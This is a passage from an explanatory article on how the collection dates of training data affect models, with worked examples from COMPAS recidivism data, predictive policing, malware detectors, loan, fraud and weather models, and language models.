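3. Suppose another defendant received a score on the same day and had a new arrest in December. This person had already reoffended within two years, so ProPublica kept the record.
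4. As a result, the dataset contains 998 people with scores from after April 1, 2014, and every one of them reoffended.

With these 998 people, 3,251 of 7,214 defendants reoffended, a rate of 45.1%. Without them it is 2,253 of 6,216, or 36.2%.

The error arises because the two labels become available at different times. A person can be labelled "reoffended" after a week, but "did not reoffend" only after two years. The same is true of loans, where a default may come in the second month but full repayment takes until the end of the term. To avoid the error, the maker of a dataset has to choose records by starting date alone, regardless of outcome. Barenstein did this, and also tried an earlier cutoff in January 2014 to allow for time people spent in jail. The reoffending rate was then 36.3%, so the exact cutoff hardly matters as long as it applies to everyone.

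The correction changes some of ProPublica's results and leaves others alone. In the table, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| Measure | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffended | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Low-risk defendants who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 32.3% | 32.3% |
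| The same, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| The same, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk score | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The error does not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. That calculation uses only people who did not reoffend, and all the surplus records belong to people who did. ProPublica also found that 48% of white reoffenders had a low-risk score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Correcting the error barely changes these figures, because the 998 extra reoffenders had almost the same mix of scores as the others.

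Correcting the error lowers the rate at which COMPAS "correctly predicted" reoffending from 61% to 52%, so nearly half of the people with a higher-risk score did not reoffend within two years. The rate falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had defended its score with measures of this kind. It calculated them from ProPublica's data and also missed the error.

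ProPublica also estimated that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores. That estimate doesn't depend on the cutoff, because the method counts each person only for the time ProPublica could observe them. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after adjusting for age, earlier crimes, later reoffending and other factors. That result is less secure, because 2,809 of the 6,172 people in its sample (45.5%) had reoffended, so the sample probably includes the surplus reoffenders too.

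The calculation may have a second problem with dates. Barenstein notes that ProPublica calculated each defendant's age as of April 2016 rather than the day of the score. Someone scored in January 2013 at age 23 would appear as 26. That would put them in the wrong age group, and ProPublica found that being under 25 was strongly linked to a higher score.

Barenstein could find the cutoff error because each record includes the date of the score. In every quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% of the defendants in the dataset had reoffended. The share was 99% in the next quarter and 100% after that. A single table of these rates reveals the error, yet researchers used the data for three years without reporting it. If ProPublica had published only the range "2013 to 2014", researchers could not have found the error from the dataset, since an overall rate of 45% doesn't look suspicious.

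### People who grew up in different years

Even when everyone has the same follow-up period, a risk model is trained on data from people who grew up at a particular time. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested how such models perform on people born later. From a sample of 1,057 people from Chicago neighbourhoods, they trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988. The models predicted whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, using factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty.

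The predicted risks were about right for the older group but far too high for people born in the mid-1990s. A model with six factors overestimated their risk of arrest by 89%, and one with 35 factors by 56%. Crime in the United States had fallen for much of the time between the two groups' youth, and the models could not account for that.

The six-factor model's predictions were too high for Black people, for Latinos, and for white people and others, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 depending on the group. Montana and colleagues conclude that the error is separate from racial bias. An earlier paper, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, likewise found no significant interaction between year of birth and race or gender.

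An error of the same size for everyone can still harm some groups more than others. As in the kidney injury example, doubled predictions matter only for the people they push over a threshold. If the police give extra attention to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, they single out people whose real risk is 20% but not those whose real risk is 10%. If more of the people at 20% live in poorer neighbourhoods, using old data mostly harms residents there.

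Dividing every prediction by two would not fully solve the problem, because the link between the risk factors and arrest had also changed. Montana and colleagues used models trained on each generation to pick out the quarter of younger people at highest risk. On average, only 53% of the people one model picked were also picked by the other. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because each model was trained on only a few hundred people. Different methods trained on the same older group agreed more often, but this doesn't show how much models trained on two small samples from the same generation would disagree.

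The researchers' data describes the general population. They expect similar errors in tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but they did not test one. A developer can run the same comparison with the birth years and arrest dates of the people in a training set.

### Police records from years of unlawful practice

Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. If officers stop people unlawfully or invent charges, those stops and charges enter the records as evidence of crime. Police departments using the forecasts may then send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more stops and produce more records.

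*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing software and where official investigations, court cases or settlements had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. In nine of them, data from the unlawful period was available to the software. In the other four, the evidence was unclear. Available data was not necessarily used, and the researchers often couldn't find out what data a system had been trained on. They chose the 13 because of their records of misconduct, so nine out of 13 is not an estimate for American police departments in general.

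Their comparison depends on setting two sets of dates side by side, as in these four cities.

| City | Documented period | Software and data |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2007–2010 | A system with police data from 2000–2009 |
| New Orleans | 2005–2011 | Palantir, 2012–2018, with police data of unstated years |
| Seattle | 2009–2011 | PredPol, from 2013, with crime data back to 2008 |
| Philadelphia | 2005–2010 and early 2017 | HunchLab, from 2013 |

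A city that buys such software can make the same comparison if it knows the date range of the training data. In Seattle, the data includes all three years of the documented period. In New Orleans, the software arrived just after the documented period, so the city would have to ask how far back the records go. If each record has a date, the vendor can also retrain the model without records from the documented period and show how much the forecasts change.

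At present nobody has to do this. Most of the 13 jurisdictions agreed to some reform of how police collect and review data, but Richardson and colleagues found that none of the legal agreements restricted the use of records from the years of unlawful policing. They recommend such restrictions, which a court could enforce only if the records have reliable dates.

A date range doesn't show what was wrong with the records or how badly it affects a forecast. The finding in Seattle, for instance, was mainly about excessive force, which distorts a list of reported burglaries less directly than unlawful arrests distort a list of arrests. A date range also doesn't show who made the records. Mesa, Arizona, uses PredPol and receives data from the Maricopa County sheriff through a regional network. A federal court found that the sheriff's officers had made unconstitutional stops. It is unclear whether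 Mesa passed any of the sheriff's data on to PredPol, and the date range alone would not show whether it did.

The dates on police records can't show which crimes were left out. In New York, some police commanders went to crime scenes and persuaded victims not to file complaints, to make the number of serious crimes appear lower. A buyer who removed every record from those years would still have no information about the crimes that officers never wrote down.

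In some places, removing the years affected by police misconduct or poor data collection would leave very little data. In 2012, the Chicago police began using a list, based largely on arrests, that ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. The list was introduced during a period, 2011 to 2016, in which federal investigators later documented unconstitutional use of force and poor data collection. Older Chicago records are not a safe substitute, since more than 100 people accused officers of torture between 1972 and 1991.

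### Whether newer data is less biased

The evidence largely supports the claim that recent data can be just as biased as old data, and one could object on that basis that collection dates don't matter. In Philadelphia, a new finding of biased practices covered the first half of 2017, when the city had been using HunchLab for about four years. In Maricopa County, officers continued to make racially biased stops between 2014 and 2017, while they were under a court order to end them.

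Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on the rebuilt Adult census data with one trained on their 2018 census data, which covers about 32 times as many people. The model trained on the older data correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. The model trained on the 2018 data identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points, so the newer and larger dataset did not close the gap. This doesn't prove that the underlying inequality grew, because both models used a $50,000 threshold, and that income was less exceptional in 2018.

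Recording when data was collected lets a user check for one source of bias, the conditions during that period, but it does not remove any bias. A user who knows that the Adult dataset is from 1994 can look up what people earned that year, and one who knows when each defendant received a COMPAS score can see who had two years of follow-up. Someone still has to correct the data, and inequalities that persist from year to year will remain in it.

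Checking police records also depends on somebody having investigated the period, which takes time. Between 2005 and 2012, the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences. The error came to light only in 2015, after the department had started working with PredPol, although there is no evidence that the misclassified records entered the software. A buyer who compared dates in 2013 would have found no problem. Richardson and colleagues point out that no method exists for identifying such practices as they happen, so a city that trains its software on the latest records has to repeat the comparison whenever an investigation or court case produces new findings.

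## Malware, loan, fraud and weather models tested in time order

Researchers usually have a date for each Android app, loan, payment or weather measurement from the start, whereas they had to repair the hospital and court data before they could reliably put its records in order. They can therefore train a model on early records, test it on later ones and measure how much its performance drops. The drop varies widely. Some malware detectors miss most new malware within two years, while weather models trained on data up to 2016 or 2017 forecast the wind in 2022 about as well as before.

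### Three rules for testing malware detectors

Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector is a program that separates it from harmless apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, wanted to know why published detectors for Android phones had nearly perfect scores when the problem was far from solved. They took 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play and other stores. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus programs. An app counted as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if four or more did. They left out the rest. About 10% of the apps were malware, in line with most estimates for Android as a whole.

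Malware detectors are usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)). Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. F1 lies closer to the lower of the two. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 apps are malware. A detector that flags 80 of them, plus 20 harmless apps, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80. If two years later it flags only 40 out of 100, and still 20 harmless apps, its precision falls to 0.67, its recall to 0.40 and its F1 to 0.50. Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, falls only from 96% to 92%, because most apps are harmless.

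Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- **Every training app must be older than every test app.** Malware comes in families of near copies. If the developer shuffles the years, the training data will probably contain a member of each family, and the detector will recognise its relatives in the test.
- **Malware and harmless apps must come from the same months.** Otherwise the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android added in between.
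- **The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.** A program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of the apps are malware, and 0.95 if 90% are.

They applied the rules to two well-known detectors. DREBIN checks an app for a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid looks at which functions in the app call which others. The table shows each detector's F1 score under different conditions.

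| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Years mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods, 10% malware | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules: trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The same years, but 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Testing in time order lowered DREBIN's score by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Time order alone isn't enough, because a high share of malware in the test also inflates scores. In the last row, with 90% malware, both detectors still seem excellent, but DREBIN's 0.94 is no better than the score it would get by flagging every app. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

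### Area under time

A single F1 for two years doesn't show whether a detector failed at once or slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated F1 for each month and summarised the curve with a measure they named area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. A detector with a perfect score in every month has an AUT of 1.

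Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months. The neighbouring pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean of those averages gives an AUT of 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT. A company that can retrain after two months should choose the detector that starts at 0.9, and one that can't retrain at all should probably choose the steady one. Because the AUT alone doesn't distinguish the two detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues planned to add the slope of the curve.

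Over the 24 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network that used the same features as DREBIN reached 0.64. MaMaDroid came last even though it had the highest published score. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months and worse after that, so which of the two is better depends on how long the user plans to keep the detector.

### Which date of an app to trust

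Testing malware detectors in time order depends on the date of each app. An Android app is a compressed archive that stores a date for each file inside it. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date on the file with the app's compiled code, known as the dex date, because AndroZoo's maintainers recommended it.

The dex date comes from the developer's computer. A developer can set it to any value before releasing the app, by changing the clock or editing the date itself, without affecting how the app runs. VirusTotal separately records when it first received a file, and the developer can't move that date back. But an app may circulate for months before anyone submits it, so VirusTotal's date can be much later than the app's creation. The two dates have the same strengths and weaknesses as a web page's claimed creation date and its collection date.

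Wrong dates usually make a detector look better than it is, because they make a time-ordered test more like a shuffled one. If someone writes malware in 2016 and dates it 2014, it ends up in the training data, and the detector learns about an attack that didn't exist yet. If an app from 2014 has the date 2016, it ends up in the test data, where the detector can classify it easily.

As a check, Pendlebury and colleagues downloaded VirusTotal's reports for 25,000 apps, about a fifth of their data, and the two dates matched every time. That makes widespread forgery in these three years unlikely. They discuss wrong dates as errors rather than deception, and advise researchers to remove apps with impossible dates and to look for apps that use Android functions introduced after the app's supposed release.

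### Detectors tested up to 2025

Two later datasets, also from AndroZoo, cover Android malware over a much longer period. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million apps dating from 2013 to 2025. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, but held out the last month of each year for a test without a time gap. The table shows the results for the type that did best in that test.

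| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The detector didn't become more suspicious of harmless apps. It simply stopped recognising malware.

F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. The team aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps in each year but found too little malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. F1 falls when malware becomes rarer, even if the detector is as good as before, so these shortages partly explain both drops. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how common malware is, so its rise from 2% to 64% is better evidence of ageing.

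In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues used 858,859 apps from the same years and trained detectors only on those from 2013. Detectors that examined an app's code and permissions had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.92 in 2014, between 0.39 and 0.44 in 2016–2017, and between 0.28 and 0.36 from 2018 on. Their ranking of apps worsened less than their yes-or-no decisions. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, while its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36. As with the kidney injury models, part of the problem is an outdated threshold, which a developer could reset using recent labelled apps.

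The two teams share several members but disagree about how much harmless apps changed. Haque and colleagues suggest that the false alarm rate stayed low because harmless apps changed little. Kamol and colleagues measured this and found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had, especially in how their functions call each other. The false alarm rate could still stay low, since a harmless app can change a great deal without starting to look like the malware of 2013.

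Neither dataset includes 2015, because the teams found too few valid entries in AndroZoo for that year. Pendlebury and colleagues had found more than 1,000 apps for every month of 2015 in the same archive. The later teams probably dated each app by when someone submitted it, and that choice of date would explain why they had too few entries for the year.

### Loans whose outcomes arrive late

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) studied 1.35 million loans from June 2007 to December 2018, 20% of which ended in default. Their model predicted default from ten facts about each application, including income, credit score and loan purpose. They trained it on loans granted by the end of 2009 and tested it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

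The model averaged an AUROC of 0.608 over the nine years, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and its ranking of borrowers gradually got worse after 2012. A model of the same type, retrained every year on loans from the previous three years, averaged 0.661.

Age may not explain the whole difference of 0.05. The early loans come from a financial crisis, and the old model may also have had fewer loans to learn from. The retrained model also used loan outcomes that no lender would have known in time. Rahman and Tabassum sorted the loans by year of issue, so the 2015 version was trained on the outcomes of loans issued as late as December 2014, but Solozobov estimates that outcomes take one to three years to arrive. A lender that waits that long has to train on older loans, so the real benefit of retraining is probably smaller than 0.05.

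### Payments that became harder to classify

In fraud detection, as in malware detection, someone is trying to get past the model. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) put a public dataset of about 590,000 payments in time order, trained an isolation forest on the first 60% and divided the rest into four equal windows. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the payments that end up alone after few splits. It relies on the assumption that unusual payments are suspicious, rather than learning from known cases of fraud.

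The fraud model's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the fourth. The share of fraudulent payments also fell, from 4.3% to 3.8%, which alone would lower F1. But if precision and recall were both 0.27 at the start, the lower share would reduce F1 only to about 0.26, so something else caused most of the decline.

Ozechi also trained a new isolation forest on each of the four windows and tested all of them on every window. The new models' F1 was 6% to 10% higher than the old model's, but they also did worse with each later window. Even the model trained on the fourth window did worse on that window than on the first, though it can't have been out of date there. Ageing is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the decline. The later payments were probably harder for any isolation forest.

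Comparing an old and a newer model on the same payments is a fairer way to measure ageing. In the fourth window, the original model scored 0.20 and the one trained on the third window scored 0.22. In the first window, the best new model scored 0.30 and the original scored 0.27, but the new model had also been trained on data from the third window, which came later.

By contrast, a random forest that Ozechi trained on labelled cases of fraud from the first 60% of the data showed no significant drop in AUROC in any window. The distribution of more than half of the inputs had changed, but the relation between inputs and fraud apparently had not. An isolation forest is more vulnerable to changes in the inputs because it can flag a new but legal kind of payment as unusual.

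### Wind forecasts in northern Norway

The strongest evidence against rapid ageing comes from weather forecasting. Conventional forecasting models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The models GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 instead learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. GraphCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and FourCastNet 3 on data from 1980 to 2016.

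Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, compared wind speed forecasts up to three days ahead with measurements from 12 weather stations. Two forecasts came from learned models, and the third was the conventional forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Including the conventional forecast helps to show whether poor forecasts in a given year were due to ageing, which would affect only the learned models, or to weather that was hard to predict, which would affect all three.

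From 2016 to 2022, the typical error was 2.89 metres per second for the conventional forecast, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3. All three did worst in 2020 and improved in 2021 and 2022. The team also ran the learned models on weather back to 2010 and found no statistically significant difference for either model between the years inside and outside its training period.

Their yearly figures could show slight ageing. In 2016 and 2017, the learned models had larger errors than the conventional forecast, by 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second, which could be chance. From 2018 to 2022, the gap was 0.07 to 0.11 for FourCastNet 3 and significant every year. For GraphCast it was 0.03 to 0.07 and significant in four of the five years. However, the gap was largest in 2018 and didn't grow afterwards, and the conventional forecast may have improved. Even the largest gap is less than 4% of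 the total error.

The result covers only wind at 12 stations. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Landsberg and Barnes that found drift in temperature forecasts. Forecasts by FourCastNet and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, were too cold for the winters from 2020 to 2025 and resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. A model can therefore stay accurate for wind while a warming climate makes it less accurate for temperature.

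### How much retraining recovers

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs new labels, which cost money. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how many labels a malware detector needs. Each month they labelled the new apps whose classifications were least certain, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. The table shows the AUT over two years.

| Apps labelled | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
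|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, one label a day recovers more than half of the performance that full retraining does. Labelling everything would take about 100 labels a day, more than the 80 that an average company can manage by hand, according to an estimate the team cites. Labelling more than a quarter of the samples adds almost nothing. Even with every sample labelled, DREBIN stays below the 0.91 it scored in the shuffled test, because each month brings malware that the detector hasn't seen.

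These figures are somewhat optimistic for the same reason as the loan figures. Antivirus programs sometimes change their verdict on an app, and verdicts take about a year to settle, so Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 to be sure of reliable labels. In the experiment, the detector receives those settled labels after a month, while a company that retrains every month would have to use provisional verdicts or check the apps by hand.

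Over longer periods, how a detector is updated matters a great deal. Kamol and colleagues tested two published updating methods, with 400 new labels a month. The better one, which used code and permissions, scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 from 2018 on, about twice the score of detectors that were not updated. The other fell to 0.21, lower than with no updates.

Frequent updates aren't always worthwhile. Rahman and Tabassum tested a rule that retrained the loan model only when the data had changed a lot. It led to one retraining in nine years and raised the average AUROC from 0.608 to 0.641, about 60% of the gain from retraining every year. They also tried correcting the model's probabilities each year with the previous year's loans, without retraining it. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the model's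 reliability varied more from year to year than without any correction. A single year's loans may be too noisy for such a correction.

### When old data is still good

A model can be retrained without discarding old records. In the malware experiment, the apps from 2014 stayed in the training data throughout. Haque and colleagues found ten malware families that appeared in every year from 2013 to 2024, and most of them kept much the same features. A 2013 sample from a family that changed little still helps a detector recognise it. The weather models learned from records up to four decades old, and in Hong Kong's hospitals, using ten-year-old data made the ranking of patients only slightly worse.

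*Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (Peleška and Šír, 2026) compared ways of using old and new records on 12 tasks from four databases, which covered online advertising, Formula 1 races, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. Five tasks required the model to predict a number. On three of these, training an existing model further worked better than training one from scratch. Neither using all records for the further training nor using only the newest was consistently better. Using all records worked better for race positions and slightly better for votes on posts, but using only new records worked better for both clinical trial tasks.

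Old records can also cover conditions that may return. In 2015, a lender that trained only on the previous three years would have had no loans from a recession. Loans from 2008 may be more useful in the next recession than loans from 2014. If each record has a date, the lender can test different periods and give old loans less weight without deleting them.

### Adversaries, changing rules and stable physics

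The table compares each old model with a fresher alternative on the same test data. The rows use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Field | Old model | Fresher alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware, 2015–2016 (AUT of DREBIN) | 0.58 | 0.82, retrained monthly |
| Loans, 2010–2018 (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.66, retrained yearly |
| Payments, fourth window (F1) | 0.20 | 0.22, trained on the third window |
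| Wind speed, 2016–2022 (error in m/s, GraphCast) | 2.94 | 2.89, conventional forecast |

Adversaries can't be the whole explanation for the top row. Malware authors do study detectors and change their code to avoid them. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, which garbles the file in which an Android app declares its permissions. But people who write Windows malware have the same motive, and *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the original study, found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files than on Android. Android itself also changes. Updates add and remove functions, and developers of harmless apps adapt, so a detector from 2013 has to judge apps built from parts that didn't exist when it was trained.

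Loan models face no comparable adversary, but lending conditions change as lenders adjust whom they accept, regulators intervene, and the economy moves through booms and recessions. An applicant with the same income and credit score can be a different risk in 2016 than in 2009.

The relation between input and outcome stays the same for wind, because air obeyed the same physical laws in 2022 as in 1979. A weather model also starts each forecast from the current state of the atmosphere, so its input is never out of date. But the climate changes, and the temperature results show that a model's forecasts can still be biased towards the conditions in its training data.

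Models often get worse with age even when no one is trying to evade them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather. They repeatedly picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and measured the error at a random later time. Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset. That figure doesn't measure how much quality declined, so a small but steady loss counts the same as a collapse. A model trained on only one year of data may also fail later because that year covered so few conditions, which makes the result hard to apply to a weather model trained on four decades of data.

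Peleška and Šír trained models on data up to successively later dates and tested them all on the same final period. In 10 of the 12 tasks, models did better the later their training data ended. But each later training set also included all the earlier data, so the improvement could come from newer records, more records, or both.

Models in the same field can decline at different rates. MaMaDroid's performance fell far more than DREBIN's on the same apps, probably because the function-call patterns it relies on go out of date quickly. The neural network, which used DREBIN's features, declined more slowly than DREBIN. On the payments, the isolation forest's performance declined but the random forest's did not. A developer therefore can't simply copy a retraining schedule from someone else in the same industry, but can use dated records to measure how quickly a particular model loses accuracy.

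## Language models tested on years they were not trained on

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of unlabelled web pages, books and articles. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from a much smaller set of labelled examples. The text used in either stage may come from different years than the text the model later handles, a mismatch researchers call temporal misalignment.

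The first large studies of this subject date from 2021 to 2023. They used models that are very small by current standards, so their exact figures are outdated, but they separate the effects of the two stages more clearly than most later work.

### News and science from after the training period

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a model with 287 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. One version learned only from articles published up to September 2017. The other learned from the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested both on predicting the text of 24,000 articles from 2018 and 2019 that neither had seen.

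The team measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the words that actually follow. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test articles | Model with recent text | Model without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
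| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

In the second news collection, about 35% of the recent model's training text came from the test years, compared with 6% in the first. This gave the recent model a much bigger advantage in the second collection, so the 16% doesn't mean that the second collection aged faster than the first.

The difference between the two versions grew over the 24 test months. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. The team picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on the first news collection was 110 for those words and 22 overall.

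A model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity than the smaller original model, but its predictions worsened at the same rate on later text. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text predicted the news better than the larger model trained without it. Lazaridou and colleagues also asked models 438 questions about who held a government office in 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier generally answered fewer correctly.

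### The temporal degradation score

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured how much temporal misalignment harms performance on particular tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, separately on labelled examples from different periods. To compare eight tasks, they reduced each table of results to a single number, the temporal degradation (TD) score.

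Let S(a→b) be the score of a model trained on year a and tested on year b. The formula compares it with the score of a model trained on the test year itself:

D(a→b) = −[S(a→b) − S(b→b)] · sign(a − b)

The sign is +1 if the training year is later than the test year and −1 if it is earlier. For each test year, Luu and colleagues fit a straight line through the values of D for all training years. The TD score is the average slope of those lines. As an example, take these invented F1 scores, in points out of 100:

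| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 75 | 68 |
| 2019 | 77 | 80 | 75 |
| 2020 | 72 | 75 | 80 |

On the 2020 test, the 2018 model is 12 points worse than the 2020 model, and the 2019 model is 5 points worse. The values of D are −12, −5 and 0, and the line through them has a slope of 6 points a year. For the 2019 test, the values are −5, 0 and 5, with a slope of 5, and for the 2018 test they are 0, 3 and 8, with a slope of 4. The TD score is the average of 6, 5 and 4, so performance drops by an average of 5 points for each year between the training and test data.

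Without the sign, the losses for 2019 would be 5, 0 and 5. The best-fitting straight line through those values is flat, so the formula would give a degradation of zero.

The TD score gives equal weight to a model's losses on later and earlier data, even though the two can differ. In the example, a model from 2018 loses 12 points on data from 2020, while a model from 2020 loses only 8 on data from 2018. A developer who wants to know how a model will do in future needs the first figure rather than the average.

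Luu and colleagues found very different scores for different tasks:

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of the US politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| How a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, organisation or place | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

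A model trained to identify political parties from 2015 tweets had an F1 of 48 on tweets from 2020, while a model trained on 2020 tweets had 78. This is partly because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020. For the Yelp reviews, the year of the training data made almost no difference.

Pretraining on newer, unlabelled text helped only a little. Luu and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 on tweets from 2020, then fine-tuned it on labelled tweets from 2015. Its F1 score on tweets from 2020 rose from 48 to 51.

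Review data doesn't always go out of date as slowly as it did on Yelp. In 2026, Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict the star ratings of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. They measured squared error, weighting the five ratings equally. The error of networks that read a review word by word rose from as little as 0.68 in the period where training ended to about 0.82 in later periods. The error of a simpler model that ignored word order rose from 0.76 to about 0.84, so the networks lost most of their lead. The Amazon and Yelp results may differ because of the products, the years or the measure. Weighting the ratings equally makes errors on rare bad reviews count for more.

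### Old pretraining and fresh fine-tuning

Labelling new examples is much cheaper than pretraining a new model, so many developers keep an old model and fine-tune it on recent data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this fine-tuning makes up for older pretraining data. The researchers pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a collection of web text, that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. For five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, they then fine-tuned each model on each year's training data and tested the result on every test year.

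A year of misalignment in the fine-tuning data lowered scores by 2.84 points on average, and a year in the pretraining data lowered them by 0.41. Fine-tuning on examples from the test year did not remove the loss from outdated pretraining data. At 0.41 points a year, a model pretrained on text up to 2013 would score about 3.7 points lower in 2022 than one pretrained on text up to 2022, even if both were fine-tuned on the same labeled examples from 2022.

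For a developer who fine-tunes a model, the dates of the labelled examples therefore matter about seven times as much as those of the pretraining text. People who use a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it have no newer labelled examples to make up for old pretraining text.

The figure of 0.41 may understate the effect of old text. Longpre and colleagues set each version's cutoff by when the text was collected rather than when it was written, so the four versions probably differ less in the age of their text than in their cutoff dates.

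In a model with only 20 million parameters, the average performance loss from old pretraining data was 0.08 points a year, and two of the five tasks showed no significant link between the data's age and performance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn the subtle features that tie text to a period. Lazaridou and colleagues had found no effect of size, but their larger model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as their smaller one, compared with 75 times in the Longpre experiment. Neither experiment gives reason to expect larger models to become outdated more slowly.

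### Web text from 2013 to 2025

The most thorough recent comparison is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026). The researchers used three pretraining collections of web pages: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). For each year of each collection, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then tested it on text from the other years.

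Their measure, excess loss, is built on the same comparison as the TD score. The loss L(s,t) is the average negative log probability that a model trained on year s gives to the text of year t, so it is the logarithm of the perplexity. Excess loss subtracts the loss of a model trained on the test year:

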